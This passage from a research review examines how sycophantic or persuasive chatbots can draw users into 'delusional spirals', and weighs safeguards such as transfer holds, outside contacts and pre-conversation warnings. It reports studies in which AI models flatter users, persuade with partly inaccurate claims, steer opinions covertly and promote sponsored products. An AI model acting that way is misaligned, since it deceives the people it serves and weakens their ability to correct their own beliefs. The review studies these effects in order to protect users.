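With *v* at 0.15 and *F* at 0.3, the truth-seeker still gains 0.09 from the conversation and the approval-seeker loses 0.09. The approval-seeker pushes back, which reveals what he wants. But because he loses by staying, he could also leave for a chatbot that agrees with him. Beaumaster and Schrater answer that he would be worse off there because such chatbots produce so many spirals, but an approval-seeker would not see it that way. If the friction were optional, he would probably never switch it on.

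The paper's main proposal, Belief Versioning, saves a copy of the user's estimated beliefs while they are still unsettled and restores it if the user seems to be resisting friction. In simulations with a bot that flattered 90% of the time, 53.6% of users became more than 90% confident of the belief it encouraged. Simple friction reduced this to 16.6% and Belief Versioning to 9.0%. Another program reduced it to zero, but only by holding everyone near 50% confidence, and Beaumaster and Schrater reject it because its users learn nothing.

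They also replaced the simulated bot with GPT-4o, told to be highly sycophantic, but kept the simulated users. About 43% of its replies neither clearly confirmed nor denied the user's belief, and the results depend on how the researchers coded those replies. If an ambiguous reply counts as agreement, the spiral rate falls from 100% to 47% with simple friction and to 16.5% with Belief Versioning. If it counts as disagreement, the rate falls from 55.8% to zero with simple friction but only to 37% with Belief Versioning. Without the sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o produced almost no spirals.

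Even under the favourable coding, the average user of Belief Versioning ended up 82% confident in the claim the bot had encouraged. The paper counts this as preserved learning because its only criterion is that average belief has moved away from 50%.

A larger difficulty is that the program overwrites the simulated user's beliefs, which no app can do to a person. The nearest human equivalent is a dated note. Before she consults the chatbot, the woman could write down what she thinks of her plan, why, and what would change her mind, and leave a copy with her sister. Rereading the note would show her how far her opinion had moved and let her ask what new evidence had moved it, though it would not restore her old opinion.

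Friction can also interrupt someone who is right, because the program has no information about which belief is true. Beaumaster and Schrater warn that an operator could steer people by applying friction only to conclusions it disliked.

### May a person resolve to ignore counterevidence?

Someone who fears being talked out of the truth might take the more drastic step of resolving now that no future argument will change her mind. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1972 lecture that knowledge seems to justify this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a parked car. If I know that my car is in the car park, then any evidence that it is elsewhere counts against something true and is therefore misleading. I should disregard misleading evidence. So if a reliable colleague tells me he saw the car being towed, I should disregard him, which is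 absurd even though each step looks reasonable.

Gilbert Harman, who first put the puzzle in print in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once my colleague has spoken, I may no longer know where the car is, so I no longer know that his report is misleading. Kripke replied that he was asking about a resolution made in advance, before the report, while I still know where the car is.

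*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) accepts the surprising conclusion that a person who really knows something, and cares only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones, may be right to resolve to ignore evidence against it. The paper distinguishes what she should do given the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. This distinction makes the conclusion more plausible but less useful as advice, because a captured person also feels that she knows, and the same resolution would protect her error just as well.

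In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor distinguishes resolving to disregard evidence from planning to avoid receiving it. He argues that such a resolution is always irrational, drawing on a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you don't have to drink it to get the money. But you know that by the afternoon the money will already be won or lost and you will have no reason to drink, so you cannot rationally form the intention at midnight. Similarly, you know now that it will be irrational to ignore strong evidence when you get it, so you cannot rationally intend to ignore it.

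Avoiding evidence is usually irrational too. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that if you give up nothing to get evidence, and you will interpret it correctly and act on it sensibly, then looking at it never lowers the expected value of your decision. Beddor gives the example of a traveller who is fairly sure which gate her flight leaves from. Suppose she is 95% sure, the departures screen is right 99% of the time, and the right gate is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Her expected value is 9.0 if she walks straight to the gate she has in mind and 9.8 if she checks the screen first.

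The theorem fails for people who will interpret the evidence badly. Beddor says that if you know you give too much credence to whatever BuzzFeed publishes, you can reasonably avoid reading it. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, disagrees with Beddor's solution to the puzzle but makes a similar exception, and extends it to people who expect to lose evidence they now have. Both exceptions fit the woman with the bicycle plan. She may give too much credence to a fluent reply, and after six months she may have forgotten exactly why the shop owner doubted her. So she has a reason to limit the chatbot but no comparable reason to avoid her sister.

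Even then, ignoring a flattering source completely would waste information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an auditor who expects a client to present a biased list of facts and is justified in ignoring it because he has independent evidence of the bias. But in Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who knew that a truthful bot always flattered her could do better by adjusting how much weight she gave each fact. By our calculation, a fact supporting her false view should multiply her odds on it by about 1.3 instead of 1.5, while a fact contradicting it should divide them by 2.25. With those weights, she would tend to learn the truth from the bot. In practice, she would have to know how often it flattered her, which the suspicious user in the simulation has to guess.

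### Binding procedure and action

Beddor's argument gives a further reason to bind procedure or action rather than belief. A 30-day hold on a bank transfer does not require the woman to disregard any argument. She can become convinced and say so, and the bank will still hold the money for the full 30 days. Beddor also notes that taking steps to make yourself drink the toxin, such as visiting a hypnotist, is different from simply intending to drink it. The hold is such a step, and it is the kind of outside mechanism Elster required.

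But a rule about procedure can still be dogmatic. If a group's leader forbids members to read critics' books, or to see their families until a course is over, the rule doesn't dictate any belief, yet it protects the group's doctrine well. Limiting someone to an hour a day with a chatbot could have the same effect if the chatbot were their only source that contradicted a controlling husband. So the rule has to be judged by how it affects the person's evidence.

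Rules about action have costs as well. Suppose the woman would lose $40,000 if she sent the money and the business failed, while a month's delay would cost her $1,000 if the business were sound. Suppose also that, if the plan is bad, there is a 10% chance that something she learns during the month will stop her. If *g* is the probability that the plan is good, the delay is worthwhile when

$$(1-g)\times 0.10\times \$40{,}000>g\times \$1{,}000,\quad\text{so}\quad g<0.8$$

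At the start, when she gives the plan an even chance, the delay saves her $2,000 in expected losses and costs her $500. A permanent ban on the transfer would be much harder to justify, because it would cost her the whole value of a good business.

### When the later self has better reasons

After six months, the woman is 95% confident in her plan. By the same calculation, the delay now saves her only $200 and costs her $950, so she wants to cancel it. She has also thought about the business far longer than she had when she arranged the delay, which raises the question of why her earlier, less informed self should overrule her.

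She may be right. If 60 people are already paying for repairs, she has learned something she did not know when she arranged the hold, and it only delays her. If her confidence rests on six months of encouraging replies, the hold is serving its purpose. She is 95% confident in both cases, so her confidence alone should not release her from the hold, though the source of that confidence might.

Salow's discussion suggests that someone consulting an AI adviser about a plan could ask, before the conversations begin, why she expects to be persuaded. If she expects a good argument to persuade her, she should already be less sure of her present view. If she expects to end up convinced whether or not the plan is any good, her later confidence will be weak evidence about the plan, and she has a reason to arrange a safeguard.

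She cannot list in advance the good reasons she might discover, because she would have to know them already. But she can specify what kind of evidence will release her from the commitment and who will check it. For example, the bank might send the money early if her sister confirms that 50 customers have paid for three months. She could accept that condition in advance without knowing how the business would turn out, and meet it later if she were right. The condition should not depend on whether her sister finds the chatbot's arguments convincing, since the chatbot could help her prepare them.

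This only partly answers the objection, because a good reason may be impossible to check from outside, or may take longer to demonstrate than the opportunity lasts. The hold should therefore end on a fixed date, even though some captured people will wait until then.

### Vows that keep people in

High-demand groups also ask people to bind themselves in advance. In *Commitment and Social Organization*, Kanter (1968) studied how nineteenth-century American utopian communities secured their members' commitment. Members sacrificed comforts and invested property, which gave them a reason to stay. They renounced outside relationships and took part in communal life, which bound them to each other. They also submitted to mortification, which broke down their former identities, and surrendered to the community's authority, which made them easier to control. Communities that lasted generally used these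 methods more than those that soon collapsed.

In a 1972 book, Kanter counted a community as successful if it survived at least 25 years. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews the objections to this work. One critic pointed out that Kanter recorded whether a community had ever practised something like celibacy but not for how long, and that counting practices does not show how strong each one was. Demanding communities may also have attracted people who were more devoted to begin with, in which case the demands did less to keep them there.

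Other researchers have nevertheless found a similar pattern. For *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century communes. According to Rubin and colleagues, they found that the requirements most closely linked to survival were the ones that were hard to fake, such as wearing a uniform, giving up alcohol or possessions, and limiting contact with outsiders. *The Success of American Communes* reports that Hugh Gardner, who studied newer communes, also found that the more successful ones required greater commitment.

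Rubin and colleagues object that survival is a poor measure of success because it ignores what members wanted from the community. By Kanter's standard, a commune that nobody could leave would count as very successful. They instead surveyed existing communities about how satisfied members were with how their community made decisions. In 215 usable responses, the decision-making structure predicted satisfaction better than any other factor. This result is partly built into the measure, because all 13 questions were about decision-making. Usually only one person answered for each community, so the survey may have missed unhappy members.

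Kanter's study still poses a problem for anyone designing safeguards, because it suggests that evidence of a commitment's strength does not show that it protects the person who made it. Sacrifice and investment work in much the same way as the commitment devices that did well in trials. Depositing money gives a smoker a reason to stay off cigarettes, just as giving her savings to a commune gives a convert a reason to stay.

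### What separates a protective commitment from a trap

The Bayesian model suggests judging a commitment first by how it affects the flow of information. A protective commitment brings in evidence that the adviser has not selected, or at least does not shut it out. A rule against talking to outsiders fails this test, even if members adopt it freely and call it a way to concentrate.

Because of the dogmatism paradox, the commitment should also leave the conclusion open. We can check whether it does by imagining the rule applied to someone who is right and to someone who is wrong. If the woman's plan is good, she loses only an evening a month by talking with her sister, and if it is bad, the talk may save her job. A vow never to doubt the plan helps her only if the plan is good.

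It also matters who gains when the user breaks the commitment or wants to leave. The bank gave the failed smokers' deposits to charity, so it had no financial reason to want them to fail. A commune that keeps a departing member's savings has a reason to make her stay. Someone who profits from the user's relationship with the AI adviser, including the company that sells it, is therefore a poor choice to hold the stake or decide when to release the user.

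A protective commitment may slow down one risky act, but it should not make it harder for the person to leave the adviser or group (their "exit cost", in Zablocki's sense). There should also be a limit on what the person loses by breaking the commitment, and a way out that does not need the adviser's approval.

| Commitment | Outside evidence | What it binds | Who holds it | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
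| A 30-day bank hold | Leaves time for it | One transfer | Bank | Checked evidence, or wait |
| A monthly talk with a sister | Adds some | One evening a month | Sister | Name another contact |
| A promise to the chatbot to tell nobody until the plan is ready | Shuts it out | Conversations with others | The user, with the chatbot's encouragement | Unclear, as she may never judge it ready |
| Giving savings to a commune | Does not affect it directly | Future independence | Commune | Leave without the money |

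Some admirable commitments fail these tests. A nun may give up her property and much of her contact with the world, knowing exactly what she is choosing. Failing the tests means that a commitment would be hard to escape if it turned out to be a mistake, and she may accept that risk. The tests are more useful for someone who wants protection and is unsure whether a particular promise provides it.

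A commitment can also stop protecting someone without anyone changing its terms, for example if the sister begins to consult the same chatbot about the bicycle business. Their agreement could name a second contact in case this happens, such as the man who used to run a repair shop.

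## Experiments on how far AI advisers change beliefs, choices and habits

Models of delusional spirals assume that a chatbot can change what people believe. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much chatbots change real people's political opinions, donations, investments, personal decisions and choice of whom to ask for advice. Each outcome needs its own evidence, because someone may come to favour a policy without acting on it, or follow a chatbot's tip about sleep without relying on the chatbot for anything else.

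### Political opinions after one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants finished 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did, or 15.2 points closer if they had disagreed with it at the start. These are averages, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

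The models persuaded best when they used many facts. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, and training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6. The researchers also trained a program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Sending the reply it ranked first raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. The researchers estimate that the best combination of methods would move people 15.9 points.

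In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive. Models that produce more claims may run out of accurate ones.

Opinions about candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chatbots that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The team ran similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. According to a reader's summary of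 the paper, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the chatbots' factual claims were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

Newer models have since beaten expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success, but AI systems including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. The debaters improved slightly after practising against the AI that had beaten them,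 but it lost its advantage over these coached debaters only when it was limited to replies of about 50 words at a human writing speed. Under these limits, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone talking to an AI adviser therefore can't count on sensing when they are being misled.

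When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation but less so about the woman with the bicycle plan, who talks to her chatbot every evening and gives its influence no time to fade. Thirty conversations cannot each add 9 points on a 100-point scale, so later ones must eventually add less, but these single-conversation experiments cannot show how soon.

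### Persuasion during ordinary use

Experiments that pay people to discuss a chosen topic measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how often such conversations arise naturally. They built a chatbot service, paid people to use it for four weeks to get them used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

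The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the proposal of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would change the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would change it by an estimated 21 points.

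The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people covertly. Participants had at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, and the share rose to 60%. If the hidden arguments affected only people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small. But most of them saw only a few passing remarks. A similar instruction had a larger effect when the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

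Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users talk about politics. This limit does not apply when someone consults an AI adviser about a plan, since the user has already raised the subject. The political experiments also differ from this situation because their chatbots mostly argued for a position chosen by researchers, whereas a sycophantic adviser strengthens a view the user already holds.

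### From opinions to signatures and donations

Changing what people think and changing what they do may require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

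The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. Asking people to plan when and how they would act, or to agree to a small step first, was more effective at getting signatures. The AI also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, while it changed opinions mainly among those who did not. It may therefore be easier for an adviser to push someone into a step they are already considering, such as resigning to start a business, than to give them the idea.

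Signing a petition takes little effort, and the donations in the experiment with professional canvassers were also small, since they came out of a £1 bonus. People who talked with an AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children gave 21.3 pence more than a control group did. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised donations by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

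Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no such effect when the AI had no instruction to persuade. Their participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant and the rest received no advice. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, and the groups did not differ significantly.

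The result is good evidence that people can like and trust an adviser without making different choices, but weaker evidence that AI advice has no effect on giving. The reported margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice. The advice also gave people little reason to change. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers did, apparently because it adapted to the user. An adviser that mostly endorses people's first intentions will not change average giving much, though it may make people surer of those intentions.

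### Following advice about money and personal problems

When a chatbot does have an instruction to steer people, it can change financial choices considerably. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 100 units each period, the shares left after fees are

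$$\text{A: }(100-2)\times 0.91=89.2,\qquad \text{B: }(100-6)\times 0.97=91.2$$

Both sums then grow at the same rate, so B is better however the index performs. For someone paying in 45 units, the same calculation gives 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B, so A is better. Researchers can therefore tell which choice was a mistake without knowing the investor's appetite for risk.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it, but when it promoted the worse one, only 34.4% chose the better. Human advisers who earned a commission had less influence, and the corresponding figures were 80.1% and 48.8%. Investors followed the chatbot about as often when told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Financial ability gave only partial protection. In one capable group, more than 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer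 than half did so after misleading AI advice (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

However, the stakes were very small. For the investor paying in 100 units, the difference between the funds works out at about 6 pence on average over the whole experiment. People might check more carefully before investing a pension, or ask someone else. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices with 400 participants, the distance between a person's first choice and the AI's recommendation largely predicted how far their final choice was from the recommendation. There was no reliable difference between the versions of the advice tested, including those that came with a rationale.

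In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British participants to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

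Of the people who had only talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the AI's advice. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of what the personal conversations added, though advice about a hobby may be easier to follow than advice about a marriage. The results rely on participants' own reports, which the researchers did not check. Some people may have exaggerated to seem cooperative, and others may have taken steps they were already planning.

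Participants followed advice on serious matters as well as trivial ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate was above 60% for advice that an automatic classifier rated as high-stakes. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Following the advice can still be reasonable, since it was rarely unsafe and a person with insomnia may be right to try an earlier bedtime. People also seem to weigh the quality of advice to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to follow moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

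### Flattery in personal disputes

An adviser can do harm in a dispute simply by agreeing with the user. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarises a study of this by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. The study first gave 11 language models questions about personal conflicts, including 2,000 based on Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On these posts and general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. This is a relative figure, so if people endorsed 40 users in every 100, the models would endorse about 60.

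More than 2,400 participants then discussed a conflict, either from a prepared story or from their own lives, with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked with the sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and said they were less likely to apologise or make amends. They also trusted its answers more and were more willing to use it again. The two groups rated their AI as objective equally often, perhaps because the sycophantic one supported users in neutral, academic language and seldom told them outright that they were right.

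Maier and colleagues object that people on Reddit are unusually argumentative, which would make the models look sycophantic by comparison. Their donation experiment avoided this problem by pairing people with live human advisers. ChatGPT still affirmed what the person meant to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The human advisers hardly ever challenged anyone outright either, which suggests that an outside contact needs explicit permission to disagree.

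The experiment with sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs measured what people said they would do about a dispute, not whether they later apologised. But it comes closer to epistemic capture than the political experiments, because the AI strengthened a view that participants already held and they could not tell from its manner that it was biased. People who become surer that they are right may be less inclined to ask the other party, who often has facts they lack.

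*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment, in which researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable steps they were considering or had already taken, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. If the effect in the title persists, it could weaken an important safeguard, contact with other people, because a person who finds a sister's company more tiring than a chatbot's will probably call her less.

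### How a month of conversation changed whom people would turn to

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial that the researchers ran with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a person, so they could say yes to both.

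Among all 981 participants in the analysis, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
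| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how a month of use compares with a month without it. The researchers assigned topics at random, so it can show whether the topic made a difference. People in the personal group moved 12.8 points further towards AI than those in the non-personal group, who hardly changed. The groups started at different levels, but a significant difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Using a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets apparently doesn't by itself make people want to confide in it.

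People whose chatbot more often expressed empathy or validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign how often the chatbot did this, and people who already wanted to confide in a chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

The final analysis included fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. Those who kept going may have enjoyed the conversations more than those who stopped, so the same routine might shift preferences less in other people. The result is also based on what participants said they would do, and the researchers did not record whom participants later called.

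A shorter experiment in the same paper found a similar effect after a single conversation. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, and the researchers then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a person. However, the person was a stranger, and the effect might have been smaller if participants had talked with an old friend.

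These shifts are modest, and nearly three-quarters of the personal group would still have chosen a person after 28 days. For precommitment, the direction of the shifts matters more than their size, because someone who names an outside contact in advance is relying on being willing to talk to that person later. Daily personal conversation with a chatbot may reduce that willingness.

### Changed opinion, compliance, reliance and capture

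Experiments have measured changes in opinion well. They have also measured whether people do what an adviser recommends, but mostly when little was at stake. Evidence on habitual reliance is weaker because it is mostly what people say they would do. None of these experiments measured capture, which would require testing whether a person can still discover that the adviser is wrong.

| Outcome | What a researcher would need to observe | What the experiments observed |
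|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Agreement before and after, compared with a control group | Shifts of about 4 to 16 points after one conversation, mostly fading within months |
| Compliance | What people do after receiving advice | Petitions, small donations and investments; personal decisions only by self-report |
| Habitual reliance | Whom people consult over weeks or months | Stated preferences after up to 28 days |
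| Capture | Whether people still seek outside evidence and respond to it | Nothing direct |

A person can show any of the first three outcomes and still be open to correction, so a direct test of capture must measure that openness. Researchers could give people a chatbot for several months while they work on a question with a checkable answer, such as how many customers a small business will attract, and randomly assign some a sycophantic version. At the end, the researchers would give everyone the same strong evidence from an independent source and record how far each person revised the forecast. They would also count how often participants had consulted other people during the study. If users of the sycophantic version consulted fewer people and revised less, even after allowing for how confident they had been, that would be evidence of capture.

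Such a trial would raise an ethical problem because it would deliberately expose people to the condition it studies. Researchers could reduce the risk by using an invented business and arranging in advance for an outsider to withdraw anyone who began to neglect work or friends. The trial would also need to last longer than the existing experiments, none of which tested a chatbot's influence for more than eight weeks. The woman with the bicycle plan had been talking to her chatbot for six months.

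## Experiments that test protections for chatbot users

Several research teams have measured how much a protection reduces a chatbot's influence on people's opinions or choices. The simplest protection is a short warning that people read before they begin. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave one to Americans about to discuss politics with a chatbot, and it roughly halved the change in their attitudes.

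### A warning before the conversation

The 3,208 participants first gave their views on a political topic, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. A random share then read the warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that a model's answers may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their view, and answered the same questions again. The first experiment was about housing policy. The second used one of 15 questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if people put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

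The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (margin of error about 37% to 60%), or about 2 points out of 100. The percentage may slightly understate the protection. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Because the chatbot argued against most participants' initial answers, this drift looks like persuasion, but a warning about AI could not have prevented it.

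In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this had no detectable added effect. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. This is probably because a chatbot arguing for one side reveals its direction within a reply or two. Participants could not tell from its arguments that someone had instructed it to take that side, or that it might be leaving things out, but the general warning covered both. Naming the direction might help more against a chatbot that hides its aim. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a point or two.

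The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI, so it apparently didn't make them dismiss the technology altogether. But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results do not show whether people who had read the warning could still learn from a good argument. Orchinik and Rand point out that their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and a warning may work differently when a chatbot tries to change a factual belief.

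### Inoculation and how quickly it fades

Psychologists have studied this kind of protection since 1961, when William McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with immunity to disease. In his theory, encountering a weakened argument against their view makes people realise that the view is open to attack, and practice in answering that argument prepares them to answer the stronger version. A warning alone can make people realise that their view is open to attack, but it gives them no practice in defending it.

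Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies the theory to AI. He argues that students whom a chatbot has fooled are more resistant than students who have only heard that chatbots make things up, and his course exposes learners to such failures in progressively more serious tasks. His only evidence is informal observation of his own students, and he acknowledges that nobody has properly tested the approach for AI. Orchinik and Rand's experiments show that a warning alone can help for one conversation. Being fooled might protect people for longer, but testing this would need a separate trial.

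The best evidence on how long inoculation lasts comes from misinformation research. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one, people read an inoculation message that prepared them for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about climate change. They saw the petition immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. Compared with people who had not read the message, those who had gave higher estimates of scientific agreement. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 (about half the initial effect) after 8 days and 0.28 after 29.

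A game called *Bad News*, in which players spread misinformation on an imaginary social network, lost its effect faster. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations at first and 0.24 after nine days, and the later figure could be due to chance. The best predictor of lasting protection was how much of the lesson people remembered. People who received the climate message again after eight days remembered it better but were no more motivated to resist. The effect for them was 0.48 at 29 days, though the difference from a single reading could be due to chance.

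Other summaries are somewhat more optimistic about how long the effects last. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reports that they last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes a study in which the benefit of a 15-minute game had worn off after two months, but remained intact for three months among people who took repeated tests, which may have worked as reminders.

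Researchers have not yet measured how long the effect of a warning about chatbots lasts. If it fades at a similar rate, a warning that the woman with the bicycle plan read in the first month would help her little by the sixth. She could put the warning in her calendar for the first of every month, although people also learn to ignore messages they see too often.

### Labels that did not protect buyers

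*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a different kind of disclosure on 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

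Of the people who used the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did. Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers told them beforehand that it would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

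The 5.7-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the labels and advance notice together removed about 14% of the chatbot's effect, measured from the 20% baseline, compared with the 48% reduction in attitude change in the political experiments. The researchers tested the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one and on newly recruited people, which weakens the comparison between the two versions. They also designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

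Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. People discussing family values usually have an opinion already and know some arguments for it, so a warning gives them a reason to fall back on what they think. The buyers had no favourite among thousands of books, and the researchers had asked them not to look up further information, so a buyer who distrusted the chatbot had little else to base a choice on. The researchers had also chosen the sponsored books at random, so a promoted book was as likely to be good as any other and buyers had less reason to resist.

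The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books. The chatbots succeeded most often when they undersold the alternatives, either by attaching caveats to unsponsored books or by describing them in a flat sentence or two. Buyers could not learn from a label on the promoted book that the one next to it deserved a better description. Occasionally the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that buyers noticed which books were sponsored but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. After the experiment, the researchers explained the scheme and let people swap their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the labelled group, nearly the same drop as in the groups that had seen no labels.

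No experiment has varied these features one at a time. But if outside knowledge is what makes a warning useful, the woman with the bicycle plan would benefit most from a warning in the first month, while she is still talking to her sister and the man who ran a repair shop. By the sixth month she would be more like the book buyers, relying on one source for both her options and their merits.

### Alerts during the conversation

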